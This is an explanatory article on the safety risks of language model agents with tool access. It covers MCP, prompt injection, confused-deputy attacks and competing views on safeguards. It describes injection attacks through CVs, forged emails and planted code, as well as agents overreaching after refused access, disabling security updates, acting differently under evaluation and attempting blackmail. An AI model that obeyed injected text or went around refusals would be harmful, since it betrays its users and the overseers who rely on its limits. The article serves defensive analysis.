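# Risks from language model agents with access to external software tools and information systems

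## How an agent uses tools, and what kinds of access it can have

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can draft a payment instruction but cannot make the payment. When software acts on its output, the model can search a mailbox, run a program or pay a supplier. Engineers call this an agent: a language model running in a loop, where the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text before choosing again. A tool is any function the agent can call this way, such as a database query, a web fetch or a file deletion.

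Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* on the site of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how a model without tools lists the steps of a task and leaves the user to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent does that work itself, so it needs much of the access that the user had. Some agents now have access to systems where failures can do serious harm. Six cyber security agencies from five countries, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. How much harm an agent can do there depends on which systems it can reach, whether it may change them or only read them, and how closely people supervise it.

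### One tool call, step by step

An agent in a company's accounts department might have three tools, which let it search the department's mailbox, query the company database and fetch web pages. A manager might ask it which suppliers the company owes more than £10,000, and whether any of them has written about the debt this week.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, executes the tool calls, holds the passwords and access keys, and enforces the agent's permissions. Before the loop begins, the harness sends the model the manager's question, along with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments.

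1. The model writes a request in a fixed format: the name of the database tool and, as its argument, a query for unpaid invoices above £10,000.
2. The harness picks the request out of the model's output, checks that its rules allow the call, and runs the query with a database password that it has in store.
3. The database returns eleven rows. The harness turns them into text and adds the text to the conversation.
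4. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model, which now includes the question, the model's own request and the result.
5. The model writes another request, this time for a mail search on the eleven supplier names, and the cycle repeats until the model's output contains an answer and no further request.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and the result of a call, but not the code that runs in between. Everything the office agent does to the outside world therefore passes through ordinary software, which people can inspect and restrict.

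The company that deploys an agent does not always run all of the agent's tools itself. Anthropic, for example, runs web search, web fetching and some code execution on its own servers, and the model may search and read several times before the company's application receives anything. The application then usually gets a record of calls that have already happened. An approval step, which makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action, therefore has to come before the call, in software that can hold the call back.

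When a tool call fails, the model also receives the error as text. If the office agent requests invoices from an impossible date, the error message is added to the conversation, and the model can correct the date and try again. Designers want this because it lets agents recover from small errors. But if a tool refuses a call because the agent lacks permission, the error message can look much the same, and the model may respond by trying another way to do what was refused.

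### MCP servers

Mail systems, databases and websites each have their own interface, so developers once had to write a separate connection for each one they wanted an agent to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared standard for these connections. An MCP server is a program that uses the protocol to offer tools to agents. The office agent might use one server for mail, another for the database and a third for the web.

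Under the current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server answers a request for its tools with a list of names, descriptions and arguments. In the specification's example, the list includes a weather tool. The agent's side calls it with the argument "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature. The list can depend on the permissions that accompany the request, so a server can offer a junior clerk fewer tools than it offers the finance director. The list can also change over time, so the tools somebody reviewed in March may differ from those available in June.

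Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses the term "host" for the software on the agent's side that does the work of the harness. In this design, the host opens a separate connection to each server, enforces permissions and consent, and does not share the full conversation with the servers. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot look into other servers, so the mail server cannot read the database. The design does less to restrict the model, which has the results from both servers in one conversation and can copy a database row into the argument of a web fetch unless the host blocks it.

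The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July also dropped sessions, so servers now handle each request separately. If a tool creates something that a later call needs, such as a shopping basket, the model has to keep the basket's number in the conversation and include it in that call. Under the specification's guidance, a server that can identify its callers should use such a number only to identify the item, and should check the caller's rights on every call.

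The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The protocol prescribes no particular way of involving the user, so the host's developer decides whether the manager ever sees a request for approval.

### Kinds of tool

The usual way to sort tools is by purpose, into three groups. This classification comes from a workshop of about 140 experts that the US standards institute NIST and its AI centre held in January 2025, which NIST wrote up in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. Perception tools, such as database lookups and internet searches, bring information in. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory stores, help the model work on the information it has. Action tools directly change something outside the agent, such as a calendar entry, a file or the position of a robot arm.

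Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of some 177,000 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute, adopts this division and adds another, between narrow tools, which work in one constrained environment, and general ones, which open up an unconstrained environment such as the whole web or a whole computer. His examples show how the two divisions cross:

| | Perceives | Reasons | Acts |
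|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Searches for tickets on Ticketmaster | Works through biomedical research questions | Sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Searches the internet | Checks any website for accessibility | Operates a computer by mouse clicks |

General-purpose tools for acting extend an agent's reach the most. A tool that sends cryptocurrency can do damage in only one way, while a tool that operates a computer can do whatever the logged-in account can do, including sending cryptocurrency. A command line gives an agent similar access. Tools are also harder to classify by generality than by whether they perceive, reason or act. Stein used a language model to classify the tools, and people who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time on perceiving, reasoning and acting, but only 72% of the time on generality.

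### Information-only access

The office agent has information-only access, which means its three tools are meant for retrieving information and writing answers, not for changing outside systems.

NIST's write-up has a second classification, based on what the tools may do (read, write within constraints, or write freely) and whether the environment is trusted. An assistant that answers questions from a company's own document store is read-only in a trusted environment. A research agent on the open web is read-only in an untrusted one. The office agent belongs with the research agent, even without its web tool, because anybody can send mail to the accounts department.

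Information-only access is defined by what a tool is intended to do, which software does not enforce. If a database tool meant for looking things up accepts any command in SQL, the standard database language, it also accepts commands that delete records. Whether a deletion succeeds then depends only on the permissions of the account the tool uses. Tools that accept whatever SQL the model writes are not unusual, and the MCP specification uses one as an example. Similarly, a web tool meant for reading pages sends a request to someone else's computer with every fetch, and that request can carry data out.

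MCP has labels that address part of this. A server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside parties. These labels are only hints, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) acknowledge in a March blog post. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so hosts must treat labels from unfamiliar servers as untrusted. Guarantees should come from network controls or from a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the tool runs. If a tool has no labels, the default is to assume that it can change data, is destructive, is unsafe to repeat, and can reach outside parties. However, many servers ship without labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply this default.

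Even accurate labels would not be enough, because the danger often comes from how tools combine. The maintainers give the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do. They borrow the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The office agent has all three, even though each of its tools could be accurately labeled read-only.

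The computer on which a tool runs can widen the gap further. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network connections and privileges that a tool inherits from its surroundings. If a machine's settings contain access keys, an agent with a command line on that machine can read them, even if the harness is designed to keep them from the model. Goel also describes agents that can start a company's automated build process, which then runs with production credentials that the agents never had. The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Agents' tools often give them more access than this, and they use it. In one of Goel's tests, an agent built on GPT-5.1 used the command line in four out of ten runs, although the task required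 only reading and writing files, the agent had suitable file tools, and nobody was attacking it. Ten runs of one agent are too few to establish a general rate.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

When the office agent answers the manager, the model predicts each next token, or word fragment, from the whole conversation so far. That conversation is one long string of tokens containing the company's instructions, the manager's question, the tool descriptions, the database rows and a stranger's mail. A clerk who opens a letter knows that it came from outside the firm, but the model can only infer where a passage came from using the conversation itself.

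In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may comply.

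Mixing data with commands is an old security problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to attacks on older telephone networks, which carried voices and commands on the same channel, so a caller could control the switches by whistling. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers prevent it in a similar way, by passing the command and the data to the database separately so that it never executes the data.

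David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that there is a good chance developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection, because a language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark which text is data and train models to give real instructions priority, but in his view the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions. His judgement is about the architecture, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks can become.

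An injected sentence does damage because of the authority that the agent already has. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for someone else's ends. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated customers' code, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the output destroyed the billing records.

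Hardy argues that the compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two apart. He proposed giving it a separate key for each file that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. Customers would supply the key for their own output, so a customer without a key to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

The remedy applies to agents only in part. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right key to each. The office agent gets its authority from the company but takes in text from everyone who writes to it, and no code separates the company's influence from theirs. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals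 Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

### Four pathways to harm

An attacker's text is one of four ways in which an agent and its tools can do harm while all the software works as designed. On the office agent they look like this:

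- Misuse by the user: an employee with no right to see salaries asks for a colleague's, and the agent looks it up because its database account can read the payroll.
- Hijacking by a third party: a stranger's mail contains an instruction, and the agent sends the customer list to the stranger's web server.
- Mistake: the agent adds up invoices in euros and pounds as if they were one currency, and the manager plans the month's payments on the total.
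- Overreach, in which the agent goes beyond its authorisation in pursuit of its task, with no attacker involved: the database refuses it a table, so it finds a private link to a copy in an old mail and opens that.

The agencies' guidance gives corresponding examples for agents with more power. In its example of misuse, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. In its example of overreach, an agent assigned to keep a system running disables security updates because they require restarts.

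These categories overlap. The salary query is also a case of a confused deputy, since the agent uses authority that the employee lacks on the employee's behalf. Stein counts hijacking as a form of misuse because somebody intends harm in both, but the defences differ. Checking the user's own rights would stop the salary query but not the stranger's mail, which takes effect while a fully authorised manager is asking a legitimate question. Stein also has a category for structural risks, where many agents act alike at the same moment and, for instance, drain a bank with simultaneous withdrawals. He considers these risks mostly theoretical so far.

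According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to mistakes and misaligned behaviour, while its tools determine whether these lead to harmful acts. He says that an agent that can only perceive has limited direct impact. This is true of the office agent, but it can still cause harm indirectly, through the manager who relies on its wrong total or the stranger who receives the customer list.

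## Five positions on how to keep tool-using agents safe

Suppose the accounts department wants its agent to pay suppliers as well as look up what the company owes them. It adds a payment tool, and a web browser to fetch invoices that some suppliers keep behind a login. The company can restrict what the agent can access, choose a model that is harder to fool, have a clerk approve the payments, or rely on the controls that protect its other software. It might also worry about what happens when thousands of other companies run the same agent.

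Writers on agent safety rarely reject any of these measures outright, but they disagree about which one an organisation should rely on most and how much to trust the others.

### Limit access first

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published their joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their argument runs roughly like this:

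1. An agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.
2. Nobody can yet check reliably how an agent will behave. Small changes of wording can alter the result of a test, tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and a model may act differently during an evaluation.
3. An organisation can restrict an agent's privileges without first solving that problem. The agencies leave this premise mostly unstated.
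4. So until testing and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should give them little to damage.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, like a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. Excess access can also spread. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first.
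- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices during set-up. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent goes on relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks cover an agent that takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its instructions, misrepresents what it did or follows an attacker's text.
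- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. A small fault in how agents hand over tasks can make them replan again and again until the system runs short of resources, after which some agents produce false outputs and others accept them as true.
- Accountability risks appear when several agents approve a payment between them and the payment turns out to be wrong. With the logs in fragments, investigators may struggle to find which agent caused the error.

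Only the privilege category is directly about access. But an agent that misbehaves for any of the other reasons can damage only what it can reach, which is why the agencies emphasize access so much.

An agent with little access also does little useful work. The agencies accept this limitation and advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now. They add that a company may do better to simplify or drop a tedious process than to hand it to an agent. They also allow access to grow in stages. They restrict agents to low-risk tasks in their introduction but write of "beginning with" such tasks in their conclusion, so the restriction looks more like a starting point than a permanent ban. They set no threshold for moving beyond it. In the accounts department, their advice would probably mean a payment credential that the harness issues for one payment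 and then cancels.

The AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of the AI industry, goes further in *Double Agents*, a brief from July 2026. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check other people's code for security flaws, and instructions planted in that code led the agents to run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Like David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Milanov and Khlaaf trace the weakness to the architecture of language models. They conclude that developers cannot fix it within the model itself. They advise against any use of agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and doubt that agents can ever be fit for such work. In another report, the AI Now Institute objects that governments are rushing military AI into use in ways that often contradict the safety standards for technologies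 such as nuclear systems.

The demonstration does not fully support this conclusion. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often it works in ordinary use. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* also explains that the agents were running in modes that let them approve their own commands. The AI Now Institute responds that a person under time pressure would often approve the command anyway. It recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data and whose output informs a safety-critical decision, even if the agent cannot act itself.

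### Improve the model

The accounts department can limit the payment tool with a simple rule, such as "approved suppliers only, up to £5,000". The browser is harder to limit, because a click on "Submit" might confirm a delivery address on one page and take out a loan on another. The harness can restrict the agent to certain websites, but it is hard to list every safe click on those sites.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a Microsoft-funded white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains why this is a new problem. Older automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, had fixed objectives, and its permissible actions and ways of failing could mostly be listed when it was designed. An agent picks its tools and intermediate steps as it goes, so its possible actions "cannot be exhaustively enumerated in advance".

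People who would put most of their effort into the model can argue that agents need general tools to be useful, and that nobody can list every safe use of a general tool in advance. Whether an action is safe depends on the task and on what has happened so far. The model can take the user's request, the web page and earlier results into account when it chooses an action, but a fixed list of permissions can't. On this view, the agent's own judgement has to be good, and developers should train and test it until it is.

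AI laboratories already do much of this work. In an essay for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025) describe how laboratories train models to refuse harmful requests and use a second model to check an agent's intended actions before software executes them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar measures, including training agents on artificial examples of attacks and in simulated environments, where a bad action harms nobody.

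Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that this can be the main defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the model often lacks the context it would need. A criminal can use one request to find personal details on social media and another to write a friendly email. Neither task is malicious by itself, and only the criminal's own software holds the plan to combine them into a fraud, so the model doesn't have the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Developers could give it more information about the user, but it would then hold more private data that somebody could steal, which goes against least privilege.

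This argument is much stronger against misuse by the user than against hijacking. When a stranger's email tells the office agent to send away the customer list, the conversation already contains evidence that something is wrong, because the manager asked about debts and nobody in the company asked for the list to be sent. A better model could notice that. Training cannot offer the kind of guarantee that protects databases, but people who favour better models need only show that the model would fail rarely, with other safeguards behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not against alignment, the training that makes a model act as its developers intend, because it has reduced harmful outputs and hinders casual attackers.

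The difficulty of listing actions also supports this position less than it might seem to. Tang and Saadé start from the same difficulty but instead recommend that organisations keep adjusting an agent's authority, and revoke it when the agent's behaviour or surroundings look risky. They also note that many products sold as agents follow steps that a programmer set in advance. A list of permissions can work well for those products. If the company pays its suppliers in the same way every month, it may not need a model to choose the steps.

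### Keep people in charge of consequential actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that an agent should not carry out any high-impact action until a person has approved it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They want organisations to classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. For the highest-stakes actions, they want several agents to agree and a person to approve as well.

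One position is that an agent can work alone most of the time, as long as it has to stop and let a person decide before the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage. Most of what an agent does is easy to undo, and mistakes there do little harm. For the few dangerous actions, a delay is much less harmful than a mistake. The person may also know things that are not in the agent's conversation, such as that a supplier has just gone bankrupt, and the company can hold that person responsible for the decision.

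Critics reply that people stop paying attention. If the accounts agent makes 400 tool calls in a day, four of them payments, a clerk who had to approve all 400 would soon be clicking without reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that wherever a person must approve every action, either the person ends up approving actions without reviewing them or a competitor with no such check wins the business. The agencies' proposal largely avoids this problem because the clerk has to read only the four payments. Narayanan and Kapoor also call approval of every action an extreme form of oversight. They prefer audits, live monitoring and interruption when something goes wrong, all of which the agencies also recommend.

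The AI Now Institute is less hopeful even about restricted deployments. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes, and of "prompt fatigue" among people who face many requests in little time. It argues that people cannot meaningfully intervene in those conditions.

Even if the clerk read every request carefully, somebody would still have to know in advance which actions are consequential. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools together in unexpected sequences, so that minor errors grow into major ones. Suppose that on Monday the accounts agent follows an instruction in a forged email and updates a supplier's bank details, which the company has classified as a routine edit. On Thursday the agent asks to pay that supplier. The clerk sees a familiar name and the right amount, and approves the payment. The money goes to a thief even though the approval step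 worked as designed.

### Treat agents as ordinary software risk

For Narayanan and Kapoor, a "normal technology" can still be a major one. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI with electricity and expects it to transform the economy, but over decades, because many bottlenecks lie between a new capability and its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. Greater capability might lead to greater power, and greater power to a loss of human control. They think people can intervene at the first of these steps, by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to expect that very capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right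 goals.

Engineers already have many ways to keep systems safe. Least privilege limits each part of a system to the access it needs. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold. Designers can also duplicate critical components, prove mathematically that code meets its specification, and make actions reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar view. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organisations to manage them within their existing cyber security frameworks.

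Narayanan and Kapoor also expect incentives to help. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anybody trusted it with consequential decisions. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the industry on safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed in both cases. Social media is their counterexample. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, and the market has not made the companies careful.

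Agents could follow either pattern. A company that loses £50,000 to a wrong payment notices the loss and knows which product to blame. If a chain of agents from several suppliers made the error, and the logs were fragmented in the way the agencies describe, the company would find it much harder to place the blame, so the incentive would be weaker.

Requiring agents to prove themselves on small tasks first is also open to some doubt, because it works only if good behaviour on those tasks predicts good behaviour when the stakes are high. The agencies warn that models may act differently under evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem, and they think defenders have the advantage because they can examine the internals of the system they are testing.

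Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with what came before. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson takes up the same question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts much of their economic argument but thinks that AI's unforeseen capabilities justify extraordinary government measures, such as restrictions on what companies may release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues more narrowly that Europe's existing rules on cyber security and AI only partly address the risks of agents and leave gaps in how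 organisations deploy, monitor and secure them.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue for resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Restricting new models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only that far behind the best ones.

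Kapoor and Narayanan make large concessions in their reply. They accept that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so their argument from slow adoption does not apply to misuse, and that early internet attacks did a great deal of damage before defences caught up. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today, and that the US government has invested little in resilience. These are some of the systems where a failure would hurt the most people. In their original essay, they had already left military AI out of the analysis and conceded that one agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data.

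Narayanan and Kapoor moved a little further after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many security practitioners saw the incident as plain negligence. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they think controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem that requires more than applying 30-year-old security methods to a new field. It also needs new research, usable tools, and companies organised so that staff use those tools. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They remain "cautiously optimistic", provided the necessary investment is made.

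### Look at many agents together

A company can do everything above and still contribute to a disaster. For example, a false rumour about a bank might appear online when 5,000 companies are using the same model to manage their cash. Each company's agent could read the rumour, recommend moving the money that morning, and get approval from a sensible treasurer. The bank could then run out of cash, even though each agent had only the access it needed and nobody had hacked any of them.

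The SIPRI essay argues that agents that work as intended can still do harm when they interact, because they fail to coordinate, their goals conflict, or a large group behaves in ways that none of its members would. Laboratories mostly test and protect their own agents individually, and no framework requires them to find out how agents from different companies interact. Boulanin and colleagues therefore conclude that making each agent safe is not enough. They call for neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact, and for shared norms of behaviour between agents.

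Their precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. They also describe a possible future in which two states' cyber security agents, one attacking and one defending, each learn that aggression works best, until the states are in a conflict that neither government chose.

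*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional failure in 2028 that spreads further. A minor bug takes down a big internet provider, and its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut new customers out. Companies switch on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Every agent does what its owner wanted. Some spread the failure because they are protecting their own systems, so better protection for each owner might not have helped.

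This position is the least proven of the five. The algorithms of 2010 were not language models, and some of SIPRI's more recent examples do not really concern interaction between agents. One is a stress test in which a single agent, Anthropic's model Claude, attempted blackmail. A closer fit is an experiment in which groups of language models developed social conventions without central coordination, though nobody was harmed.

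Supporters can reply that we should expect little evidence when almost nobody runs the tests. They can also explain this neglect. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* argues that companies will pay to defend themselves, so consultants write about threats to companies, while preventing a failure of the whole system falls to governments, which have hardly begun to discuss it. Boulanin and colleagues add that safeguards are costly and awkward to introduce once everyone depends on a technology.

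### Where the disagreements lie

The five positions are compatible as lists of things to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put access limits first, but they also recommend training against attacks, human approval, ordinary security practice and analysis of how failures spread from one agent to another. An organisation could adopt all of it. The hard choices come when a safeguard costs money or usefulness, and they depend on questions of fact:

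- How near are agents to critical systems? In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and Boulanin and colleagues described agents that managed calendars and booked flights. A year later the agencies wrote that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. If they are right, there is less time to learn from small failures.
- Does information-only access bound the harm? Stein expects it to limit direct harm. The AI Now Institute would keep even an agent with such access away from untrusted data if people rely on its answers for safety-critical decisions.
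- Can developers make models reliable? The AI Now Institute believes that the underlying flaw is permanent. Those who would improve the model need only a failure rate low enough for the other safeguards to cope with, and how low that is depends on what the agent can reach.
- Do people catch bad actions? Approval steps are worth much less if reviewers are tired, or if the harmful step looked harmless when the company classified it.
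- Can limits on access hold without making the agent useless? A narrow payment tool is easy to restrict. If the most valuable agents turn out to need a browser or a whole computer, then either the limits loosen or the organisation gives up much of what it wanted the agent for.

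## What the published tools let agents reach

No public register lists the systems that agents can reach. The nearest substitute is a count of the tools developers publish for agents. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. He sorted them by the kind of work they support, whether they read or act, and how much is at stake in that work.

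### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, a user's mark of interest. Adding servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from two popular lists gave him 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates and projects without stars, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions named their tools. About a quarter of the candidates remained. The model identified each server's tools from the project's README file, so the dataset contains developers' descriptions of their servers, which nobody checked by running them.

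The same model then matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which contains 18,796 task descriptions. The full list is too long for the model to read at once, so it chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 clusters within that field, then one of about 47 tasks within the cluster. Stein relies mainly on the broad fields because the narrower choices were less reliable.

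Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers. They chose the same broad field as the model for 78% of servers and 74% of tools. The model put 68% of servers in the software field, so a checker who always answered "software" would have matched it about 68% of the time, which makes the 78% less impressive. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32 for servers and 0.57 for tools, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.7 for perceiving, reasoning and acting but only 0.3 for generality, so Stein's figures for general-purpose tools are less certain.

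To estimate stakes, Stein used an O*NET survey question about how workers' decisions affect other people or the employer's image, reputation or finances. Each tool got the rating, from 0 to 100, of the occupation it supports. He counted ratings below 50 as low stakes and ratings above 75 as high.

This is a rough stand-in, because it rates the job rather than the tool. Software that processes medical images gets a clinician's rating even if it cannot authorise a prescription, and a systems administration tool gets a medium rating even if the system belongs to a hospital. Stein did not use O*NET's separate "Consequence of Error" item, which sounds closer to what a safety analyst would want. The medium band is also very broad and includes the average job. According to Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, an unofficial copy of the O*NET data, the average occupation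 scores 3.78 out of 5 on the question Stein used, or about 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What the tools do

In Stein's dataset, 67% of the tools are for software development and other IT work, and servers for such work account for 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. The number of tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

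Of the published tools, 51% are for perception, 13% are for reasoning and 36% are for action, meaning they can change something. But action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools make up only 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Of those general-purpose downloads, 94% involved tools that can act, for example by operating a browser or running code.

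A few products largely determine these percentages. Stein could match only 3,854 of his servers to download figures, which came from npm and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python packages. On npm, 13 servers accounted for 79% of the downloads. The registries count packages, not the individual tools inside them, so he assumed that one installation meant one use of every tool on the server. When a developer installs Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a browser, all of its tools for clicking and typing count as used, even if the agent only reads pages. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers want agents that can operate browsers and computers, but much weaker evidence of how often agents act.

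### Tools for critical sectors

Seven of the 12 fields cover most of the work that people have in mind when they worry about critical systems, apart from finance. Stein's counts for them are small:

| Field of work | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and public safety | 336 | 3,423 |
| Healthcare | 186 | 1,642 |
| Infrastructure design and construction | 114 | 1,450 |
| Transport and logistics | 190 | 1,358 |
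| Industry and agriculture | 59 | 664 |
| Environmental management | 27 | 232 |
| Energy | 19 | 199 |

Together they make up 5% of the tools and about 1% of server downloads. The high-stakes servers Stein found include ones for medication management, tax filing, drone navigation and legal documents. But tools in high-stakes occupations mostly handle the less consequential parts of the job. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than expected given the stakes of its occupations.

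The table sorts tools by subject, not by what they connect to. One of the 199 energy tools could compare household tariffs and another could send commands to a power plant, and each would count as one tool. The table can also omit tools that have access to a grid operator's systems. If the operator's engineers use an agent to maintain their servers, the agent's tools are classified as software and don't appear in the table.

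### Newer and larger counts

Stein's collection is no longer the largest. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) combined the listings of 17 marketplaces and found 124,267 distinct servers. They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the servers' source code, which is a better guide to what a server offers than its README. More than half of the valid listings came from six Chinese marketplaces. Stein placed only about 5% of downloads in China, but he used a registry with mostly Western users, so he probably understates Chinese activity.

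Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools under software development, compared with Stein's 67%, and conclude that MCP has expanded beyond it. Much of the difference probably comes from the categories. Tang and colleagues have separate groups for infrastructure, artificial intelligence, data, security and the web, and many of those tools would fall under Stein's single IT field. They also count every tool equally, whether or not anyone uses it, and at least half of the projects they examined have two stars or fewer. Their result is therefore compatible with software work dominating actual use.

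The larger count is less helpful for critical systems than its size suggests. Its 18 top-level groups include healthcare and finance but not energy, transport or public safety. The "infrastructure" group probably covers cloud servers and networks more than power lines. The count also leaves out closed-source servers and those that run only on their owner's machines, and a company would probably use servers like these to offer access to a sensitive system.

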